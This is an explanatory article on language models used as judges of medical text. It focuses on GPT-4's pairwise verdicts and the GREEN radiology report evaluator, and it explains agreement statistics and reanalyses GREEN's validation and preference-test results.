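# GPT-4 as a pairwise judge of medical text, compared with rubric-based evaluators such as GREEN

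## Language models as judges of medical text, and how agreement with experts is measured

Language models write a growing share of medical text, including draft radiology reports, discharge summaries, letters to patients and answers to health questions. Other language models now grade much of this text, a practice usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT). A judge is a language model that assesses text, usually from another model. An evaluator consists of the judge, its prompt, its output format and the rule that turns its output into a score.

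Two evaluators that use the same judge model can give very different results. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to math questions. With an ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt also included a solution that GPT-4 had already worked out independently, it did so in only 3 of 20. In medicine, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented *GREEN*, an evaluator that relies less on the judge's overall judgment. The judge counts the errors and correct findings in a radiology report, and a formula computes the score.

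The use of language models as judges in healthcare has grown quickly. In their scoping analysis *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (May 2026), Li, Li and colleagues found 134 studies that used a language model as a judge on a clinical or healthcare task. Seven date from 2024, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

### Why medical text is hard to grade

Clinicians are the obvious graders of medical text, but they are too slow to grade a model's output every time a developer changes the model. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of language model judges in healthcare, describes a study in which physicians took around 10 minutes to rate one summary of a patient's record, while the language model judge took 22 seconds. In another study, three clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against the patients'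 records, or a little over seven minutes of clinician time per statement.

Clinicians also disagree with each other. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a public dataset in which six radiologists had counted the errors in generated chest X-ray reports. For clinically significant errors, those that could change a decision about the patient's care, the average correlation between two radiologists' counts ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It varied with the type of error and how the reports had been chosen. It therefore makes sense to compare a judge's agreement with experts to human-human agreement, which is how well experts agree with each other on the same items and can be low.

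The older alternative to expert reading is to count shared words. BLEU and ROUGE, two scores from the early 2000s, compare a generated report (the candidate) with the radiologist's own (the reference). BLEU measures what share of the candidate's word sequences also occur in the reference, while ROUGE mostly measures how much of the reference occurs in the candidate. *RadEval* (2025) notes that both remain popular baselines because they are easy to compute and need no medical annotation.

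Suppose the reference reads "No evidence of pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion," meaning that no air has leaked around the lungs and there is a little fluid around the left one. A candidate that reads "Evidence of pneumothorax. Small right pleural effusion" contains six of the reference's eight words, but it reports a pneumothorax that isn't there and puts the effusion on the wrong side. A second candidate, "The pleural space holds no air on either side and a little fluid on the left," is correct but contains only three of those words.

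Tests on radiology reports show that overlap scores can stay high despite a serious error. For *ReEvalMed*, Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite chest X-ray reports so that each contained one serious error of a chosen kind, and clinicians checked the rewrites. Reports that put a finding in the wrong place, such as rib fractures on the right instead of the left, still averaged 88 out of 100 on BLEU and 94 on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Reports with a negation error averaged 83 and 89. Overlap scores also penalize correct statements that are worded differently. *RadSight* (2026) points out that they mark a report down for writing "heart enlargement" where the reference has "cardiomegaly", which is the same condition.

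Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RadSEM*, took 599 texts describing imaging findings, each with one rewrite that kept the meaning and one that reversed it, and checked which rewrite each metric scored higher against the original. ROUGE-L favored the faithful rewrite in 47% of cases and BLEU-4 in 49%, both close to chance. GREEN, which relies on a language model, did so in 98%. This is a strong result, but the test was easy because a complete reversal of meaning is a crude error.

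### Three judging formats

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), a study from University Hospital Essen in Germany, divides current practice into three formats.

In pairwise comparison, the judge is given two texts and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. For example, it might compare two discharge summaries of the same hospital stay and pick the more complete one.

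In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one text at a time, often with a separate score for each criterion. For example, a summary of nursing notes might get 4 out of 5 for organization and 2 out of 5 for accuracy.

The third format is pass-or-fail. The judge reads a text, such as a letter to a cancer patient, and reports whether it contains a harmful error like a wrong drug dose. This is the closest of the three formats to a safety check. If the judge misses an error, a dangerous letter goes out; if it raises too many false alarms, staff stop looking at them. Mistakes in the other two formats cause harm earlier, when a hospital or developer uses the scores to choose a model and picks the wrong one.

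A rubric-based evaluator is usually a stricter form of pointwise scoring. The judge answers set questions, such as how many errors of each type a report contains, and a fixed formula computes the score from the answers. These scores can also be used to compare two texts, by scoring both and choosing the higher. Pairwise verdicts cannot be converted back into scores, because one report can be better than another whether both are fine or both are dangerous.

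### Where pairwise judging came from

Pairwise judging became popular through research on chatbots. For the MT-Bench benchmark, Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions on subjects like writing, math and coding, and collected answers from six models. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare pairs of answers and vote for the better one, and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs.

On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. These well-known figures exclude ties. With ties included, agreement was 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random voting. GPT-4 also showed considerable position bias, which is a judge's tendency to change its verdict when the two texts swap places. On a deliberately hard set, where both answers came from the same model, it gave the same verdict in both orders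 only 65% of the time. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran every comparison twice and counted a flipped verdict as a tie. This favors GPT-4 in the 85% figure, which excludes those flipped verdicts and is based on 859 of 1,343 votes.

The result was still a fair finding about general chat in 2023, and it gave developers a cheap substitute for human voters. But the voters were not clinicians, and the paper notes that it looked at helpfulness and largely neglected safety. Agreement between GPT-4 and the humans rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones. The grading format made little difference. When GPT-4 graded each answer alone and the higher grade won, it still agreed with the humans 85% of the time, excluding ties. Pakull and colleagues also found position bias outside chat, in every judge they tried on German discharge summaries.

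### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is accuracy against the experts' choice. A judge that picks the same discharge summary as the experts in 70 of 100 pairs has an accuracy of 70%, while guessing would give 50%. Accuracy depends heavily on what counts as the experts' choice. In their scoping analysis, Li and colleagues mention a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

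Accuracy has a worse problem when one answer is much more common than the other, because a judge can score well by always giving the common answer. Suppose experts pass 90 of 100 patient letters and fail the other 10. Judge A passes every letter. Judge B fails ten letters, five of them rightly. Both judges have an accuracy of 90%, although only Judge B catches any of the letters that experts failed.

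| Measure | Judge A (passes everything) | Judge B (finds 5 of the 10 bad letters, 5 false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Share of bad letters found | 0% | 50% |

Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC are two versions of chance-corrected agreement, which subtracts what guessing would produce. Both use the same formula,

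(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and differ in how they estimate chance. Kappa takes each rater's habits as given. The experts pass 90% of letters and Judge A passes 100%, so luck alone would have them agree on 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 90% of letters, and kappa is zero. For Judge B the chance term is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, which leaves (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44.

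Kappa can be low even when two raters agree on nearly every case, if one category is rare. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) call this the "kappa paradox" in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. For example, in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. One of those pairs had a kappa of 0.57 but an AC1 of 0.76.

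AC1 avoids the paradox by estimating chance from the average of the two raters' pass rates. For Judge B that average is 0.9 and the chance term is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is 0.88. AC1 equals kappa when the two categories are equally common and stays close to the raw percentage when they are not. This makes it appealing but also dangerous, because in the table it puts the judge that never finds a bad letter slightly ahead. Some papers report both coefficients, as *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* does for scans of hip and knee implants. A weighted version, AC2, gives partial credit for near misses on a graded scale. Geijer and colleagues warn against applying the verbal labels for kappa values ("moderate", "substantial") to AC1, though the Essen audit does grade its AC values that way.

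Macro F1 handles rare categories more directly. For each category, precision is the share of the judge's labels for that category that are right, recall is the share of true cases that the judge finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these F1 scores, so the ten bad letters count as much as the 90 good ones. Judge A has an F1 of 0.95 on passes and 0 on failures, for a macro F1 of 0.47. Judge B has 0.94 and 0.50, for a macro F1 of 0.72.

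Kendall's tau is one measure suited to scores and rankings. It runs from −1 to 1 and compares how often two raters order pairs of items the same way and the opposite way. Yang and colleagues made five versions of each of 2,448 radiology reports, from a harmless rewording to a complete reversal, so that the right order was known in advance. Five versions make ten pairs, so an evaluator that orders eight correctly and two wrongly has a tau of (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. GREEN averaged 0.53 on this test, slightly below the simplest form of BLEU at 0.56, so its 98% on reversed meanings did not extend to finer differences. RadSEM, which Yang and colleagues were proposing, reached 0.96, but the test was built around the kind of error RadSEM measures.

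Tau measures only how well two raters agree on order. Suppose a clinician scores four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Tau and the ordinary correlation are both a perfect 1, even though the judge is too lenient on every summary. Mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between two raters' scores, does reflect the difference and is 1.0 point here. For comparison, the radiologists in the dataset that Ostmeier and colleagues used differed from one another by an average of 0.83 clinically significant errors per report. Mean absolute error can also be misleading, because a judge can have a low error without distinguishing good summaries from bad ones. If nine summaries out of ten deserve a 4 and one deserves a 1, a judge that always answers 4 is off by only 0.3 on average.

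The intraclass correlation compares the variation between items with the variation between raters, and its value depends on which version is used. The consistency version ignores a constant offset between raters, so the lenient judge above scores 1, but the absolute-agreement version counts the offset as disagreement and gives 0.77. Geijer and colleagues insist that authors report which version they chose, since readers cannot interpret the number otherwise.

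### How well judges match experts in health care

The published results look very uneven. In the scoping analysis by Li and colleagues, 13 studies reported correlations between a judge's scores and those of experts, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. Raw agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 in 13 studies, and Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten. One study had 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59 on the same data, a milder case of the problem with the patient letters.

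Most of the weak results come from open-ended material such as counseling conversations, where the criteria are subjective, while the strong ones tend to come from narrow tasks with explicit criteria. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, from September 2026, is a more recent example of a strong result on a narrow task. Its judge sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories, using the same classification scheme as the physicians, and agreed with them 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85.

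These are only rough guides, because the studies differ in task, prompt and choice of experts, and Li and colleagues sensibly decline to pool them into one estimate. The most common judge in their collection was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer judges may well do better. But the choice of model explains only part of the spread. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.88 when it assessed the quality of medical images and a correlation of 0.48 with experts on the safety of counseling replies. Claude Opus 4.6, a much later model, had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts and 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts.

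## GREEN: scoring a radiology report by counting errors

GREEN, short for "Generative Radiology Report Evaluation and Error Notation", scores a generated radiology report by comparing it with the radiologist's report on the same scan. Ostmeier and colleagues wrote a prompt that has GPT-4 list a report's errors and correct findings, then trained a much smaller model to produce the same lists. Code extracts the counts from the model's answer and computes a score between 0 and 1.

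### The prompt

The prompt contains the reference report, the candidate report and six types of error to look for. The types come from *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023), a set of expert error counts. In the table's examples, the reference report reads "Small left pleural effusion, larger than on the previous scan. No pneumothorax."

| Type | Error | Example in the candidate |
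|---|---|---|
| (a) | Reports a finding that isn't there | "Small left pneumothorax" |
| (b) | Misses a finding | No mention of the effusion |
| (c) | Puts a finding in the wrong place | "Small right pleural effusion" |
| (d) | Gets the severity wrong | "Large left pleural effusion" |
| (e) | Makes a comparison that the reference doesn't make | "The heart is smaller than before" |
| (f) | Leaves out a change since an earlier scan | No mention that the effusion has grown |

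For each type, the judge counts clinically significant and clinically insignificant errors separately and describes each error in a few words. It then lists and counts the matched findings, which are those that both reports state. The prompt doesn't define "clinically significant", so the judge has to decide which errors qualify.

The prompt also contains conflicting instructions. The judge has to count findings that the candidate misses or makes up, which appear in only one of the two reports, but a note under the criteria reads "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports." A judge that followed this note literally would never count an error of type (a) or (b). The sample output in the paper includes both types, so GREEN does count them in practice, but the note can't make those counts more reliable.

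The paper prints one of GPT-4's answers in full. The reference report describes faint infiltrates (hazy patches) in the "upper middle right field" of the lungs and a doubtful patch behind the heart that suggests an infection. The costophrenic sinuses, where fluid would collect, are clear, and there is nothing else of note. The candidate report places the infiltrates in the "upper dorsal right field" and calls them "subpleural" instead of "faint". GPT-4 counted one significant location error and three matched findings. It didn't mention the change from "faint" to "subpleural", and two of its three matches were statements that something was normal.

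### The formula

The score is the number of matched findings divided by the matched findings plus the significant errors:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

The infiltrate report therefore scores 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If nothing matches, the score is 0. Insignificant errors don't affect the score.

GREEN can rank reports differently from a plain count of errors. Suppose report A has two matched findings and one significant error, while report B, on a more complicated scan, has eight matched findings and two significant errors.

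| | Matched findings | Significant errors | GREEN score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 2 | 1 | 2 / 3 = 0.67 |
| Report B | 8 | 2 | 8 / 10 = 0.80 |

A plain count ranks A higher because it has fewer errors, while GREEN ranks B higher because a larger share of what the judge counted was right. Every significant error could harm the patient, and B has two, which supports ranking A higher. But a plain count penalizes reports on complicated scans because there is more to get wrong.

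The score depends only on the ratio of errors to matches, so a report with eight matches and four significant errors scores 0.67, the same as report A. Each additional error lowers the score by less than the one before. With eight matches, the first error lowers it by 0.11 and the fourth by 0.06. When nothing matches, a report scores 0 whether it has one error or ten.

The formula also gives every significant error the same weight. If the judge classifies both errors as significant, missing a pneumothorax, which can be an emergency, lowers the score as much as writing "moderate" instead of "small". Later evaluators weight errors by severity.

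Normal statements make this worse, because they count as matches. Suppose the reference reports a pneumothorax and makes seven normal statements, such as a normal heart size and no effusion. A candidate that gets the seven normal statements right but misses the pneumothorax, the one finding the patient's doctor needed to know about, scores 7/8, or 0.88. Repeating text can also raise the score, even though it adds no information. *RadMatch* (2026), which presents a newer radiology evaluator, repeated the text of each candidate in ReXVal, and the average GREEN score rose by 0.08. Report generators trained on GREEN scores have also learned to repeat text.

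Another problem is that there is no fixed rule for what counts as one finding. "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax" could be one matched finding or two. If the report has one significant error elsewhere and no other matches, its score is 0.50 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. Yang and colleagues argue that error counts in general depend on choices like this, and the arithmetic supports them. They consider GREEN very useful for finding and explaining errors, but think that a benchmark score may need stricter rules about what to count as one item.

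### Training a small model to imitate GPT-4

GPT-4 took up to 22 seconds per pair of reports, and hospitals can't freely send patient records to a commercial service. Ostmeier and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 only to produce training data. They put together 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports from six public datasets, 20,000 by each of five methods:

- pairing a reference with a random other report
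- removing and shuffling sentences of the reference
- having a trained model write a report from the same X-ray
- picking the most similar report by BERTScore, a measure that compares words in context
- changing details of the reference, such as whether a finding is present, how large it is or where it is

The mix ranges from reports on unrelated patients to near copies, so a model trains on both very bad and very good candidates. Only the third method produces the kind of text GREEN is meant to grade.

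GPT-4 then annotated every pair. On the 10,000 test pairs, it counted an average of 3.1 significant errors, 0.15 insignificant errors and 2.1 matched findings per report, so it called only about one error in twenty insignificant. Many of these pairs were badly mismatched, so serious errors were to be expected. Still, the split between significant and insignificant errors made very little difference here, and the missing definition in the prompt may be part of the reason.

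The candidates for the small model were open models from 2023 with 2.7 or 7 billion parameters, some of which first received extra training on medical text. Each learned to reproduce GPT-4's whole answer, including the explanations. A medical version of Phi-2, the smallest model, matched GPT-4 most closely. Its counts of significant errors differed from GPT-4's by 0.63 on average, compared with 0.70 for a medical version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

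The order reversed when the models were compared with the radiologists' counts in ReXVal. The average error was 1.54 for the medical LLaMA-2, 2.08 for the medical Phi-2, and 1.51 for GPT-4. LLaMA-2 without the medical text had an average error of 2.62. Ostmeier and colleagues chose the medical LLaMA-2 as the GREEN model. They used ReXVal both to choose the model and to report its performance, so the reported results may be slightly too good, but the effect is probably small because there were so few models to choose from.

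This training method doesn't seem to need 100,000 pairs. In *LLM-RadJudge*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 count errors of the same six types in 10,197 pairs and trained a 7-billion-parameter biomedical model on GPT-4's answers. The smaller model's counts had a Kendall's tau of 0.75 with the radiologists' counts in ReXVal, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4's.

GREEN takes about one second per pair when it processes several at once. It also produces what Ostmeier and colleagues call the GREEN summary, a written summary for developers. For each error type, the software collects the judge's explanations across the whole test set, groups similar sentences together and prints the most typical sentences from the largest group. In the paper's example, the typical made-up finding is "Small right pleural effusion", so a developer can see that the generator repeatedly reports small right-sided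 effusions that aren't there. Because the summary covers the most common errors, it may omit a rare but dangerous one.

### Validation against six radiologists

ReXVal contains 50 chest X-ray studies with four candidate reports each, or 200 pairs. Six board-certified radiologists, who did not know where the candidates came from, counted the significant and insignificant errors of each type.

The candidates were real reports, not model-generated ones. Yu and colleagues searched a large collection for the reports most similar to each reference according to four automatic metrics, including BLEU and BERTScore. This gave the radiologists reports close enough to the reference for them to pick out individual errors. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may therefore be less informative about generated reports that are far from the reference. The design probably also puts the four metrics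 at a disadvantage, since each is tested partly on reports chosen for their high scores on it.

Ostmeier and colleagues compared each evaluator with the radiologists' total error counts, which include insignificant errors. The table leaves out the sign of tau, since a higher score should go with fewer errors.

| Compared with the radiologists' total error count | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 |
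| ROUGE-L | 0.56 |
| GREEN score | 0.63 |
| GREEN score computed from GPT-4's counts | 0.64 |
| GREEN's total error count | 0.79 |
| GPT-4's total error count | 0.79 |
| Agreement between experts | 0.81 |

GREEN's total error count comes close to human-human agreement, and the difference of 0.02 is well within the margin of error for 200 pairs. The GREEN score, which most people report, does much worse and is only a little ahead of ROUGE-L.

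The main reason is that the radiologists counted errors, which is the quantity GREEN's total estimates. The score divides by a number that includes matched findings, which the radiologists never counted. A radiologist who agreed with GREEN about every error in reports A and B would rank A first, while the score would rank B first. Even a judge that counted errors perfectly would therefore have a tau below 1 once its counts were converted to scores.

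The score also ignores insignificant errors, while the radiologists' total includes them. *RadMatch* reports that its own error count had a tau of 0.79 on ReXVal when it included all errors and 0.72 when it included only significant ones. The difference is probably smaller for GREEN, which learned from a judge that rarely labeled an error insignificant.

In *CREPE*, Cho, Jang and colleagues (2025) reran both versions of GREEN on ReXVal and got nearly the same results, a tau of 0.63 for the score and 0.78 for the count. But in 26 of the 200 pairs, the candidate is identical to the reference. Any sensible evaluator rates an exact copy as perfect, so comparisons between a copy and a different report are easy, and they make up about 23% of all the comparisons behind tau. Without the 26 pairs, tau fell to 0.50 for the score and 0.73 for the count. The score is therefore considerably worse at ranking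 imperfect reports than its result on the full set suggests.

The plain count is not the better evaluator for every purpose. Ostmeier and colleagues point out that a total gives serious and trivial errors the same weight, and that new metrics may overfit to this one benchmark. In a separate test on radiologists' preferences between two reports, the GREEN score did slightly better than the count.

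### How far apart the experts are

A tau of 0.81 means the radiologists ranked the reports in much the same order. Wang and colleagues compared each radiologist with the other five and got similar taus, from 0.74 to 0.82. But the number of errors the radiologists found still varied a good deal. The two with the closest counts differed by an average of 0.5 significant errors per report, and the two furthest apart differed by almost 1.4.

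GREEN differed from the individual radiologists by 0.7 to 1.5 significant errors, or 1.03 on average. The paper describes this as within the bounds of the experts' own differences, which averaged 0.83. That is a little generous. The radiologist who differed most from the others did so by 1.04 on average, so GREEN behaves roughly like the most unusual member of the panel. (These gaps can't be compared with the 1.54 given earlier for the same model. The distance to the radiologists' average can't be larger than the average distance to each of them, so the paper must have calculated the two figures differently.)

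The paper also compares the GREEN score's tau of 0.63 with a range of 0.48 to 0.64 between experts. This makes the score look as good as a radiologist because the range comes from an analysis of individual error types, on which experts agree less than on totals. For the total error count, 0.81 is the fairer comparison.

Among error types, GREEN's clearest weakness is location. Its counts of location errors were off from the radiologists' average by 0.21 per report, compared with 0.13 to 0.16 for the six radiologists and 0.15 for GPT-4. Location was the only type on which GREEN did worse than GPT-4 and all six radiologists. The comparison favors the radiologists somewhat, because each of them contributes to the average, but it doesn't favor GPT-4. Since GPT-4 did well with the same prompt, the small model must have lost the ability in training. A location error is often a single wrong word,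 such as "left" for "right", but it can have serious consequences. Other metrics share this weakness, as none of those in *RadEval* tracked location errors on a newer set of expert counts.

The pattern is reversed for missed findings, where GPT-4's counts were off by 0.43 per report and GREEN's by 0.38, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for the radiologists. The small model seems to have learned this weakness from GPT-4. The note about evaluating only findings that appear in both reports is an obvious possible cause, but the comparison can't separate its effect from GPT-4's own limits.

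### Abdominal CT and other scans

Ostmeier and colleagues also tried GREEN on other kinds of imaging. They made another 50,000 pairs from reports on X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound, partly by asking GPT-4 to insert errors into real reports, and had GPT-4 annotate them as before. On these pairs, which averaged 2.24 significant errors per report, the chest X-ray version of GREEN's count was off by 1.05. Further training on the new pairs reduced the difference to 0.61.

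The harder test used abdominal CT reports from Stanford, which were not part of the training data. These reports are long, and each pair had an average of 9.2 significant errors and 8.6 matched findings. The chest X-ray version was off by 5.3 significant errors. The version with extra training was off by 3.1 significant errors and 3.6 matched findings. The GREEN score looked better than the counts behind it, with an average error of 0.17, probably because mistakes in the two counts partly cancel out in the ratio.

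These results are too limited to support the paper's claim that GREEN has a general understanding of medical language across types of scan. The test used only 15 pairs of abdominal reports and appears to have compared GREEN's error counts with GPT-4's, so it mostly measures how well the small model imitates GPT-4 on unfamiliar text. The paper concedes that GREEN may need further training for each new type of scan. *RadEval* has since added a lighter version of the model that covers several types.

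*Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) applied GREEN's formula to CT at a much larger scale, comparing two versions of a report generator on 3,039 test cases. One version had 253 more matched findings than the other, an improvement of 1.4%, or about one finding in every 12 cases. The paper calls this clinically meaningful. A sample of this size largely averages out random counting errors but does not remove systematic ones. If GREEN miscounts CT findings by a margin similar to that in the abdominal test, radiologists need to check a difference this small before anyone relies on it.

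## The GREEN preference test: GPT-4's direct verdicts against two radiologists

Ostmeier and colleagues also tested whether several evaluators could predict which of two flawed reports a radiologist would prefer, since ReXVal's error counts only show how well an evaluator finds errors. Two radiologists chose between pairs of generated reports. When GPT-4 read both reports and gave its own verdict, it matched the radiologists on 23% of the pairs. When it counted the errors and correct findings in each report and GREEN's formula turned the counts into scores, the report the radiologists preferred scored higher in 68% of the pairs.

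GPT-4 predicted the radiologists' choices far better through its error counts than through its direct verdicts. But the direct verdicts agreed with the radiologists only 23% of the time, which is oddly low because a coin toss would do much better. The most likely reason is how the test handled ties.

### How the test worked

The test used 100 chest X-rays, the 50 from ReXVal and another 50 picked at random from the test portion of MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of X-rays and reports. An image-captioning model generated two candidate reports for each X-ray. It combined an image encoder with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and was further trained on MIMIC-CXR. The paper doesn't explain how one model produced two different reports, but the usual way is to run it twice with some randomness.

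Two board-certified radiologists, one with more than 5 years of experience and the other with more than 25, saw each X-ray alongside its two candidate reports. Each radiologist picked the report they preferred, with no ties allowed, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. If they picked different reports, Ostmeier and colleagues treated the two reports as equally good and dropped the pair.

The test compared GREEN's score with a plain error count to see which comes closer to a radiologist's overall judgment. A radiologist who compares two reports weighs serious errors, trivial errors and correct findings by intuition, and nobody knows the weights in advance. Ostmeier and colleagues also wanted to see whether GREEN could automatically generate preferences for training.

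The evaluators had the reference report instead of the X-ray the radiologists used. GREEN selected the candidate with the higher score, and the plain error count selected the one with fewer total errors, significant and insignificant. Ostmeier and colleagues tried both methods with error counts from the small GREEN model and from GPT-4.

For the direct verdict, GPT-4 received the reference and both candidate reports in one prompt. The prompt described the candidates as the work of "two AI assistants", although one model had written both. The instructions were to ignore length and style and focus on clinical accuracy, "especially for positive findings (i.e., diseases)". GPT-4 had to compare the candidates with the reference, then label the first report better than, worse than or equal to the second.

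### The results

| Method | Accuracy against the radiologists' choice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's direct verdict | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Fewer errors, counted by GREEN | 0.57 | 0.43 to 0.70 |
| Fewer errors, counted by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.47 to 0.74 |
| Higher GREEN score | 0.62 | 0.49 to 0.75 |
| Higher score from GREEN's formula and GPT-4's counts | 0.68 | 0.55 to 0.79 |

These figures come from the version published at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and are identical to those in Ostmeier and colleagues' earlier preprint. Some other results changed. For example, the correlation with radiologists' error counts for RadGraph, an older metric that compares the medical terms in two reports, was 0.47 in the preprint and 0.57 in the published version.

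### Why 23% is hard to interpret

GPT-4 could answer "equal", but the radiologists couldn't, and the pairs on which they disagreed were no longer in the test. Every remaining pair had one right answer, and "equal" was never it. GPT-4's accuracy is therefore the product of two numbers:

accuracy = (1 − share of "equal" answers) × accuracy on the other pairs

The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4 answered "equal", so its accuracy of 0.23 could mean different things. If GPT-4 answered "equal" on 60% of the pairs and was right on 60% of the rest, its accuracy would be 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, close to the published figure. It would then be a cautious judge with a slight ability to pick the better report. If it never answered "equal", it would have picked the worse report about three times out of four. The table shows what different shares of "equal" answers would imply.

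| Share of "equal" answers | Accuracy on the other pairs | Accuracy if each "equal" counts as half right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 0.23 |
| 33% | 34% | 0.40 |
| 54% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 58% | 0.53 |
| 66% | 68% | 0.56 |
| 77% | 100% | 0.62 |

The share can't be above 77%, because GPT-4 got 23% of the pairs right. It was probably above half. With fewer than 54% "equal" answers, GPT-4 would have done worse than a coin on the pairs it decided, and it's hard to see why a model with useful error counts would systematically favor the worse report. (A coding mistake that swapped the two labels could have this effect, but nothing in the paper points to one.)

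The last column shows the average result if a coin toss settled every tie. GPT-4's direct verdicts would then match the GREEN score's 0.62 only if GPT-4 had been right every time it made a choice. A little over 0.5 is more realistic. Ties can therefore explain why the result is below chance, but they probably don't explain the whole gap to 0.68.

The accuracy expected from guessing is also different here. A judge that picked one of the three labels at random would match the radiologists on 33% of the pairs, which is inside GPT-4's interval of 0.13 to 0.36, so the test can't distinguish GPT-4's verdicts from random labels. For a method that always picks one of the two reports, guessing gives 50%. That figure is only approximate for GREEN and the error counts, because two candidates can tie on score or number of errors, and the paper doesn't explain how ties were handled. If ties counted as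 wrong, the four accuracies based on scores or error counts are somewhat too low. This could also favor the score over the plain count, because the score can separate reports that tie on errors. For example, if two reports have two errors each, but one has three matched findings and the other has five, their scores are 0.60 and 0.71.

Radiologists often declare ties too when they have the option. In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (2020), two radiologists judged which of two generated reports was factually closer to the reference, and they frequently answered "No difference". The paper explains that many of the X-rays were normal, so both models wrote similar reports, and that on some of the others, each model got part of the abnormalities wrong. GREEN's pairs came from a single model, so close calls were probably at least as common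 among them.

The treatment of ties can greatly change a reported result, as it did in the chatbot study by Zheng and colleagues. GREEN's test counts ties against GPT-4, while *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023) counts them in the AI system's favor. Radiologists in the 2023 study compared generated reports with the original ones and could call them equivalent. The paper reports that the generated report was "better or equivalent" in at least two out of three cases.

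A low figure like this is easier to interpret if the paper states its scoring rule. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well evaluators order candidate reports for the same X-ray by subtracting the wrongly ordered pairs from the correctly ordered ones and dividing by all pairs, including ties. On this measure, a judge that declares 60% ties and gets 60% of the remaining pairs right scores 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08, just above zero. A judge that prefers the worse report gets a negative score, so a reader can tell it apart from one that mostly declares ties. GREEN's accuracy figure of 0.23 could come from either kind of judge.

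### How many pairs were left

The paper doesn't state how many of the 100 pairs remained after the exclusions, but the confidence intervals allow an estimate. For a proportion p measured on n pairs, a 95% interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to each side. The GREEN score's interval extends 0.13 to each side of 0.62, which gives an n of about 54. The other four intervals give values between 51 and 58.

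The accuracies narrow down the sample size further, because each must be a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of pairs. Between 48 and 59, only 53 produces all five published figures, with 12, 30, 32, 33 and 36 correct answers. Sample sizes of 47 and 60 also produce them but fit the intervals less well. Because this is inferred from rounded numbers, the true sample size could be somewhat different.

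If about 53 pairs remained, the two radiologists agreed on about 53% of the pairs. Two people tossing coins would agree on 50%.

This matters more than the exact sample size because it suggests many of the radiologists' choices were close to arbitrary. Suppose one report was clearly better in 10 of the 100 pairs and the radiologists guessed on the other 90. They would agree on the 10 clear pairs and, by chance, on about 45 of the rest, leaving 55 pairs in the test. A perfect judge would get the 10 clear pairs and about half of the 45 right, for an accuracy of 59%. The GREEN score's 62% would then be about as high as any evaluator could be expected to reach. The radiologists may instead have disagreed because they had different but consistent standards. One might always prefer the report that misses fewer findings, and the other the report that invents fewer. The 53% agreement rate doesn't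 show which explanation is correct.

Dropping the pairs with disagreement also removed every pair for which "equal" could have been correct. Suppose GPT-4 answered "equal" on 60% of the 47 dropped pairs. If the reports in these pairs were equally good, as the paper reasons, GPT-4 would have been right on 28 of them. Adding its 12 correct answers on the other pairs gives 40 out of 100. A method that always picks one of the two reports would get all the dropped pairs wrong, so the best result in the table would fall from 36 out of 53 to 36 out of 100. The 60% is an assumption, but the example shows that excluding these pairs could change which method scores highest.

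### GREEN against a coin toss and a plain error count

The small sample also limits the conclusions about GREEN. The GREEN score's interval, from 0.49 to 0.75, includes 0.50, so the test doesn't show that the score beats a coin toss. The same is true of both error counts. Only the score calculated by applying GREEN's formula to GPT-4's counts has an interval that stays above 0.50.

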